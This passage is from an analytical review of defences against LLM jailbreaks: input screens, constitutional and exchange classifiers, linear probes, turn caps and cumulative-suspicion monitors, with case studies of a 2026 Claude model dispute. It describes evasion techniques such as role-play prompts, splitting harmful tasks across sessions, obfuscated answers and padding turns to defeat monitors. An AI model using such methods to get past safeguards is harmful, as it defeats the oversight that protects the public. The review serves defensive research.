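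The attackers also did not adapt to the defences. This strengthens the main conclusion, because defences that fail against prompts copied from public forums are unlikely to do better against someone trying to evade them. The audit did not test output classifiers or stronger system prompts, and it did not systematically measure how often the defences block harmless requests.

### The cost of false alarms

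Rao and colleagues report that their SVM has an accuracy of 93.4% and a specificity of 96.5%. Specificity normally means the share of harmless requests that a screen lets through, and they use it that way in their discussion. In the earlier example of a million requests that include 1,000 attacks, such a screen would raise about 35,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 1,000 attacks, fewer than 3% of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

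Their results table implies a worse false-positive rate, about 13%. The table treats harmless prompts as the class to be detected, so 96.5% is the share of attacks blocked and 87.0% is the share of harmless prompts that pass. The table's accuracy and precision fit only this reading. At that rate, the same million requests would produce roughly 129,500 false alarms and 965 correct flags, so under 1% of flags would be right. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this because about two-thirds of the prompts in the dataset were attacks.

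The SVM's benefit was also small in absolute terms. Rao and colleagues sent 1,456 attacks through two other screens without the SVM, and 719 reached gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Only 15 succeeded, because the model refused or failed to carry out the rest. Adding the SVM reduced successes to zero but blocked about one in eight harmless prompts. An operator could block fewer harmless prompts by giving flagged prompts a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them.

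### Judging what the user wants

A more careful check could assess what the prompt is meant to achieve. The role-play story alone provides little evidence of this. In the 2024 MIT thesis *Generation, Detection, and Evaluation of Role-play based Jailbreak attacks*, Johnson trained classifiers to predict whether a role-play prompt would defeat a model's safeguards, using only the prompt with no harmful request attached. Most of the designs were not accurate. The request itself should be more informative, since Chowdhury and colleagues found that models still represent it as harmful when it appears inside a role-play prompt.

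DoubtProbe, introduced in June by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), examines the request in two ways. In one branch, a language model turns the prompt into a structured summary, and a second call rebuilds the prompt from the summary alone. A third call compares the result with the original and blocks the prompt if important details have disappeared. Attackers often split a harmful goal into pieces, for example across several blocks of code, and a summary tends to lose the pieces. In one test case, the rebuilt prompt described a generic coding task and left out the contents of the code, and that omission was enough for DoubtProbe to block the original prompt.

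The other branch is a semantic audit, in which the model checks whether the original prompt is a request for practical help with wrongdoing. DoubtProbe blocks a prompt if either branch flags it.

With Qwen2.5-72B as both the protected model and the screen, average attack success across nine sets of attacks fell from 23.7% to 3.3%. For harmful requests hidden in code, it fell from 15.2% to 0.1%. The result was weakest for role-play. Attack success fell only from 42.8% to 24.9% on 390 "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play an AI without rules.

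Yin and colleagues' tests of each branch alone help explain this. The summary-and-rebuild branch barely changed the attack success rate on these prompts, leaving it at 42.3%, because a coherent story survives summarising. The semantic audit alone reduced it to 32.6%. Blocking every attack that either branch blocked alone would leave the rate at about 32% or higher, but the full system reduced it to 24.9%. In the full system, the auditor also sees the rebuilt prompt and checks whether rebuilding softened a harmful goal, which may account for the extra gain.

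DoubtProbe blocked 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests that look suspicious. With Llama-3.1-70B in place of Qwen, those rates rose to 6.8% and 2.3%. Neither set of prompts was designed to test fiction. A novelist's long character brief might lose details in the summary and be blocked, but Yin and colleagues did not measure this.

The reported delay is only 5%, because the main model writes its reply while the screen runs and the front-end holds the reply until the verdict arrives. That figure comes from ten prompts, five harmless and five harmful. It also doesn't reflect the four extra calls to a large model that each request needs, or the fact that the user can't watch the reply appear word by word. In the same tests, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of the role-play prompts to 1.5%, but it also made the system refuse about 96% of harmless prompts and added a delay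 of 13 times the normal response time. Pratap and colleagues saw almost no effect from SmoothLLM, so the two groups probably set it up differently.

When attackers could revise their prompts against DoubtProbe, three automated methods succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals. The strongest evolves fluent prompts over many generations.

In *GuardrailAgent*, published in November, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that depends more on recognising known attacks than on judging intent. It compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks and blocks close matches. A language model then checks the remaining prompts against summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. If a prompt passes, the system compares the main model's answer with about 900 stored answers from successful jailbreaks. When this check finds a match, the system adds the prompt to its store.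 In one test, the system started with no stored examples and reached 80% detection after about 90 attacks.

The full system detected every prompt from two well-known role-play templates. But Chang and colleagues cite one public collection as the source of both templates and some of the stored prompts, so this result mainly shows that the matching works. The system detected 87.5% of a separate set of jailbreaks collected from real users, but only 70% to 77% of attacks from PAIR, a method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. The three protected models were old and weakly defended, which matters less for the prompt check than for the answer check.

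Chang and colleagues also tried to evade the store by replacing words with synonyms. Of 1,440 attacks, 232 no longer matched a stored prompt, but the strategy check caught most of these and only 20 produced a jailbreak. The rewriting targeted only the similarity score, so an attacker who targeted both checks might do better.

GuardrailAgent flagged 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts (1.6%). Chang and colleagues print two examples, both innocent role-play: a software engineer mentoring interns and a tour guide planning a day in Rome. They matched stored "jailbreaks" that were themselves a harmless coding-tutor persona and a travel-planning template. Only 100 of the test prompts used role-play. If all 16 false alarms came from that group, the false-positive rate for role-play would be 16%, but Chang and colleagues do not give the breakdown. The role-play rate matters most for a companion app or a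 writing tool. The prompt check also takes 6.8 seconds on average and the answer check another 3.6, which is a long wait in a chat.

On the same million requests, either system would still raise roughly 16,000 to 19,000 false alarms, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct. These estimates depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used. Llama Guard 4, a screening model from Meta, flagged 0.1% of Chang and colleagues' harmless prompts, while Yin and colleagues found that it led to refusals on 10.3% of their ordinary instructions. An operator therefore needs to measure false alarms on its own product's traffic.

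One of DoubtProbe's failures would be difficult for any input screen to avoid. The prompt asked for fiction that included procedural detail about evading the law. The summary preserved the request, so the comparison found nothing missing, and the auditor did not judge the request clearly harmful. A vague scene would have been harmless, but one precise enough might have worked as instructions, and an input screen has to accept or reject the prompt before the model writes the scene.

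## Judging the request and the answer together

A classifier that reads the model's answer can check whether a fictional scene contains a working procedure, instead of guessing from the prompt. To be useful to an attacker, the answer has to contain the information they want, whatever story they invent to get it.

Checking only the answer leaves a gap, because an attacker can have the model disguise harmful content. In one attack on Anthropic's safeguards, the model called dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so a classifier given only the answer could misclassify it as a recipe. An exchange classifier also processes the request, so it can detect where the user set up the substitution. Anthropic adopted this design in 2026 after finding such gaps in its earlier one.

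### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes that earlier design, which starts with a constitution, a set of written rules that sorts content into harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The harmless categories help keep the classifier from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry.

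A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to some of them. The meaning stays the same, so the classifier is trained on many versions of the same harmful question. An automated attacker adds new attacks, and contractors supply ordinary requests as further harmless examples. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

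Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks the whole request, and it also learned to block users' attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier estimates, at each token the model writes, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The front-end stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore watch an answer appear word by word, which DoubtProbe does not allow, but they keep whatever appeared before the stop.

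Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most blocked questions in a domain. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than would be acceptable in a product. A more practical version stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

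A software bug let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. An operator therefore has to test the whole path from the classifier to the user's screen, because a correct classification won't stop flagged text from reaching the user if the front-end acts on it too late.

### Why Anthropic combined the two classifiers

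*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports two types of attack that got past this design. A reconstruction attack scatters a harmful question through harmless material, such as a large body of code, and has the model reassemble it. An obfuscation attack has the model disguise its answer with metaphors or substitute names.

Such disguises make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

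The exchange classifier replaces both older classifiers. It reads the prompt first, then checks the answer in small batches as it arrives, always together with the prompt. A scattered question often becomes recognisable when the model starts to reassemble it. Anthropic did not need a new training method, because its ordinary input classifier worked well on full exchanges. But the exchange classifier is larger than the old output classifier, so the system cost about 50% more to run.

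Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answer. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

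The rate fell by more than half, but this could easily be luck. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about 4.2 vulnerabilities. If they occur independently, the chance of finding two or fewer is

P(X ≤ 2) = e^(−4.23) × (1 + 4.23 + 4.23²/2) ≈ 0.21

So a classifier no better than the old design would do this well about 21% of the time. The old rate is an estimate from only 13 cases, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the figure to about 25%.

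Attacks on the new design also took longer to find, though this comparison rests on even fewer cases. Four of the 13 attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions, and participants reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### A cheaper system

Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of it is wasteful. Anthropic next built a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier for the final decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without disrupting users, because a flag only leads to a second check. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The cascade, newer models and faster software together reduced the computation needed for the exchange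 classifier by a factor of 5.4.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. At each token t, the probe calculates a score

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is the list of the model's internal numbers at that token, taken from every layer, and w and b are learned. A higher score means a higher estimated probability of harm. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

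Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word cannot stop an answer. The second deals with the labels, which apply to a whole exchange even though the probe has to judge it partway through. Suppose two answers open with the same chemistry lesson, and only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the lesson, although the lesson is harmless. Anthropic instead gives the training error at each token a weight of

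exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all the scored tokens s in the exchange, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. The probe can then rate the shared opening as harmless at almost no penalty. But a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer gets a heavy weight, which is appropriate because a single flag would cut off the rest.

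On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful ones, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The attacks in this test were fixed and did not adapt to the probe.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier, and the front-end blocks an exchange when a weighted combination of the two scores is high enough. The table compares the four designs and lists the compute each uses relative to the old one.

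| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

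If the final design had the old vulnerability rate, a result as low as its single vulnerability in 198,000 queries would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together provide stronger evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four designs were equally robust, a gap that large would arise less than 5% of the time. But this calculation treats queries as independent trials, although one skilled attacker may send thousands. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through. The newer designs are probably more robust, but the data cannot show by how much.

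Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The two-stage cascade gives reason to treat this result with caution. Participants in the bounty programme found no attack on the cascade that answered all eight questions in enough detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, which a determined attacker could also have.

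Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of that drop preceded the new design, since Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for its own rebuilt version of the old one. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade does. On a million requests it would block about 500, compared with 730 for the rebuilt old design, and these totals include correct blocks. DoubtProbe would raise far more false alarms than that, but it screens for every kind of wrongdoing, while this classifier covers only a few types of weapon.

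An operator who rents a model cannot use a probe but can run an exchange classifier, because it needs only the text. An operator who hosts an open-weight model could train both.

### When a second detector helps

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the front-end blocks a request if either one flags it. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, and the second detector only adds false alarms.

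A cascade that blocks only when both stages agree catches fewer attacks than either stage alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, two stages that each catch 90% of attacks together catch 81%, because an attacker needs to fool only one of them. In return, the cascade raises fewer false alarms and uses less compute. The first stage has to be oversensitive because any attack it misses gets through. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

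Once the final system has escalated an exchange, it combines the two scores as

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

so that strong suspicion from one can outweigh mild doubt from the other. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.2. With a threshold of 1, the front-end would block the exchange even though the classifier alone would have passed it.

Cunningham and colleagues found that pairing a probe with a text classifier missed fewer attacks than using either alone, while pairing two text classifiers of different sizes helped only modestly. The two text classifiers ranked attacks more similarly than the probe and a text classifier did. All three were trained on much the same examples, so the difference probably comes from the probe reading the model's internal state rather than the text. A disguise that makes the text look innocent may still leave traces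 in that state. The researchers chose the weights for combining the detectors on the same data they used for the test, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

These detectors can still fail together. Both follow the same constitution, so a danger missing from it will probably get past both. A bug like the one that leaked 128 tokens defeats any number of detectors placed before it. When an attacker splits a task into harmless parts, neither the probe nor the classifier has anything to flag in any single exchange.

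### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic extended this design well beyond weapons when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the launch announcement, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. A flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. After a false alarm, the user therefore usually still got an answer, though one of somewhat lower quality. An attacker who triggered the classifier got only the help that Opus 4.8 would have given anyway.

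The classifiers worked well when nobody was trying to evade them. Anthropic's system card reports that they flagged 407 of 410 sessions in a test of writing software exploits. But the flag came after an average of 27 turns, so an agent could do a fair amount of work before the front-end stopped it.

Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents to write the prompts, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the others contained only general, public information. It also said that Pliny had talked the model out of its own refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers running.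 Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless stated that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days.

The two sides were partly using different definitions of a jailbreak. Pliny counted any answer that the model was supposed to refuse, while Anthropic counted only meaningful help with serious harm. The fallback adds to the confusion because an answer that a user gets after triggering the classifier may come from Opus 4.8, which could explain why some of the screenshots did not come from Fable 5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the public evidence does not show that Pliny obtained anything the classifiers are meant to block.

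On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The order barred access for foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Published accounts suggest that the suspension was caused by a different jailbreak from the one Pliny claimed, although the timing could suggest a link. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The jailbreak Pliny claimed was found by someone else, worked differently and produced different output. Anthropic does not mention Pliny in its account, which is the main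 public evidence of the government's reasons.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

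### Published limits and a severity scale

After the return, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
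| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs or captured malware | Allow |

Outsiders can test Fable 5 against the list. Getting it to write ransomware is a jailbreak, unlike getting it to debug a program.

Anthropic also proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

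Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw back then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On this scale, the Amazon finding would probably score at or near zero, since every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The US government had considered the finding serious enough to justify emergency controls. A shared scale might have narrowed that disagreement, but a weakness of this one is that it rates each jailbreak against other available tools, including other AI models. As those models improve, the same dangerous help gets a lower score, even though it is just as useful to a criminal. Anthropic is also proposing the standard by which others would judge its own failures, although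 it is drafting that standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

### The cost of a wide safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that shifts the classifier's verdict only slightly will get one of these requests through rather than a dangerous one. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

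Mowshowitz defends this choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The classifiers sent users back to Opus about 5% of the time, and critics compared this with an ideal product that would do so 1% of the time. Mowshowitz argues that the realistic alternative was no public release of Fable, which would have left everyone using Opus all the time. This is a good argument for releasing a new model with a wide margin, but it weakens as the developer gains time to improve the classifiers.

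Security professionals bear much of the burden. Campbell and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse genuine defenders by mistake, but Fable 5 blocks penetration testing and bug bounty work on purpose. Anthropic accepts that these tasks are part of professionals' daily work, but the classifier receives only the exchange and cannot confirm that a tester is authorised. Anthropic directs these professionals to other models through a user verification programme.

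The margin also affected people with no interest in hacking. The classifiers covered some frontier AI development, and Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. In biology, Fable 5 initially passed almost every question to the weaker model, including everyday ones about symptoms and test results.

Anthropic narrowed the biology margin in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic reports that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research but gives no recall figures, so readers cannot tell whether the change weakened protection. Requests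 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

Fable 5.1, released in September, narrowed the cybersecurity margin. According to its Anthropic system card, any user can now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Claude Opus 5. It was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls and go back to an earlier point whenever the classifiers blocked it. These results suggest that the original margin was wider than necessary.

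False positives still lower performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), points out that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two are the same model, and the gap comes from cybersecurity safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo also notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The weaker model a user is sent to can therefore also be easier to attack.

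Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the current version, Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026) confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these safeguards are still the only difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

### How much work a universal jailbreak takes

Tests with known attacks are a poor guide to how long these safeguards will last. Before Fable 5's launch, one outside partner asked the model harmful cybersecurity questions using 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it never complied. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed its own attack on the same safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 includes the Institute's interim findings from June 2026.

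Within a few hours, the Institute's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agents, and it sometimes got the model to make several malicious tool calls in a row. They had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, but could not yet get it to complete long attacks reliably. The Institute was still working on the attack when the model launched. It warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time for testing and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

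Other testers had less success. In a public bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task, and no universal one. They could not automate attacks through direct access to the model or rewind a conversation after a block. The security firm Trajectory Labs found a jailbreak that let it exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt it from an earlier version of the safeguards. The firm also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but these did not work on other tasks.

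Anthropic reports that the same firm spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, the firm did get a working exploit by splitting the job into requests that the policy allows and having a weaker model supply the crucial steps. Requests that stated the real goal triggered the classifiers.

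Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The Institute's partial success after about two days suggests this estimate was roughly right or slightly optimistic. A few days of expert work would deter most individual criminals, but a well-funded group could afford it, and a finished jailbreak can spread to people who could not have built it. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps all traffic on these models, including that of business customers, for 30 days so that it can look for attacks visible only across many requests.

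## Limits on long conversations and split requests

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss a harmful task that a user splits into many harmless-looking requests, a technique known as decomposition. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for help with moving a website, then for a password-reset email, then for a tidy-up of some demo content. The results include a login page that captures passwords, a targeted email and a harmless-looking link, which together make a working phishing kit.

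An operator can respond by counting the turns in a conversation (a turn is one user message and its reply), adding up evidence of harm as the conversation goes on, or combining an account's activity across separate conversations (sessions).

| What the operator tracks | What this can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in one conversation | Attacks that need a long conversation | Short attacks, and long ones that resume in a new conversation |
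| Evidence of harm across turns | A harmful goal that emerges gradually | Attacks in which every turn looks ordinary, and parts requested elsewhere |
| Activity across an account's sessions | Parts of a task requested days apart | Work spread over several accounts or providers |

### Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat

The best-known turn cap dates from February 2023, when Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts to the testers, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies with the wrong tone. The company believed long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

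On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the model's context after each session. In its data, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, or roughly 25 turns. Many testers still asked for longer chats, and within a week Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, explaining that the original cap was a response to "a handful of cases". By June it allowed 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

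The cap was mainly meant to keep answers useful. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), which describes the product's safeguards, lists the cap under "Limiting conversational drift" and covers misuse separately, under classifiers and standing instructions to the model. Bing Chat is therefore weak evidence for using caps against jailbreaks, although provoking a chatbot into odd replies is similar to jailbreaking it.

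### Attack success over several turns

Better evidence would have to show that attackers need long conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 proprietary models, which used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks that could adapt over several turns. Attack success ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% with a single prompt and from 7.9% to 88.3% over several turns. The table shows eight of these models.

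| Model | One turn | Several turns | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |

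The Nova results show that the two tests differed in more than length. An attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns alone could not make the same attacks less successful. Cisco used a different set of attacks for each test, which may also explain some of the increases in the other models. The multi-turn attackers could also rephrase after a refusal, and that advantage comes as much from trying again as from having a long conversation.

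The tests therefore show that a good single-turn score does not guarantee resistance to a persistent attacker, but an operator cannot use them to decide where to set a cap. Conley and Chang do not report the average number of turns in the attacks. Of the five strategies they compare, Crescendo, which escalates gradually, had the lowest success rate, at 20.0%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.9%. They also tested the models without the filters that a finished product would add.

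Two benchmarks link attack success to conversation length. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), models' safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns rose from one to six.

But the effect may depend on the technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI payment agent to make transfers it should not make. With forged receipts, they succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Other techniques gained little from multiple turns. False claims of authority succeeded in 5 of 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 of 17,666 multi-turn attempts, and direct requests succeeded in 1 of 13,188 and 3 of 12,730. Nearly all of the increase came from forged receipts, but an average over all attacks would have suggested a general weakness to long conversations.

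### Attack length and ordinary use

Successful attacks are often short. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers gradually steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving information about biological weapons within five turns. Even Bing Chat's original cap would have allowed a conversation that long.

Many honest conversations are even shorter, but some are far longer. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. These had a mean of 4.62 turns and a median of two, though some ran to hundreds. People may be more likely to share long or interesting conversations. In WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent, the mean was 1.61 turns and the median was one. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas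 and Lin (2026) counted only conversations in which the user replied to at least one answer, and found means of 6.9 exchanges in ShareChat and 3.3 in WildChat.

A cap of three or four turns, just before the decline that *SafeDialBench* reports, would not affect the typical user, but it would interrupt people who rely on long conversations, such as a programmer tracking down a bug or a novelist developing a character. A cap of 30 turns would spare most of them but still allow every attack described above.

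The attacker can also open a new conversation. This removes any persona or story built up over earlier turns, but they can paste back whatever they still need. Starting afresh may even help with a split task. Isak and Dressman gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and making a petrol bomb. They sent the parts all at once, over several turns of one conversation, or in a new session for each part, and ran each combination 20 times. They counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist.

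The average success rate was 18.7% for a single message, 26.0% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures, probably because no session contained the whole plan. The success rate did not rise in every model, and exceptions included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Where it does rise, a strict turn cap could push attackers towards using separate sessions, which work best.

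### Adding up evidence across turns

A sequential monitor reads the conversation so far after every turn and decides whether to let it continue. One way to make that decision is to keep a running total of suspicion,

G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + l_i), with G_0 = 0

and to stop the conversation when G_i reaches a threshold h. A separate scorer rates how harmful turn i looks, and l_i is the natural logarithm of how much more likely that rating is in an attack than in a harmless conversation. If the rating is equally likely in both, l_i is zero. If it is about 7.4 times as likely in an attack, l_i is 2. Ratings that are more typical of harmless conversations give negative values. The total can't fall below zero, so a user can't build up credit with a long innocent opening.

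In the following invented examples, the threshold is 3 and both users are trying to assemble a phishing kit.

| Turn | Conversation A: l_i | A: total G_i | Conversation B: l_i | B: total G_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.3 (stop) | 0.7 | 0.9 |

No single turn in conversation A reaches the threshold, but the total does, and the monitor stops the conversation at turn 4. The user in conversation B words each request more innocently, so the total ends at 0.9 and the monitor never raises an alarm.

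Statisticians call this rule CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Among rules with the same false alarm rate, its worst-case delay in detecting a change is close to the shortest possible. That guarantee requires l_i to average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins. Conversation B's average of 0.1 barely meets this condition.

Padding the conversation with harmless turns also weakens the rule. If the user in conversation A inserted two such turns, worth −1 each, after turn 2, the total would fall from 1.7 to zero, and the final request would raise it only to 2.0. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch this version but also stop more honest users.

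### The 93% result and the 2026 audit

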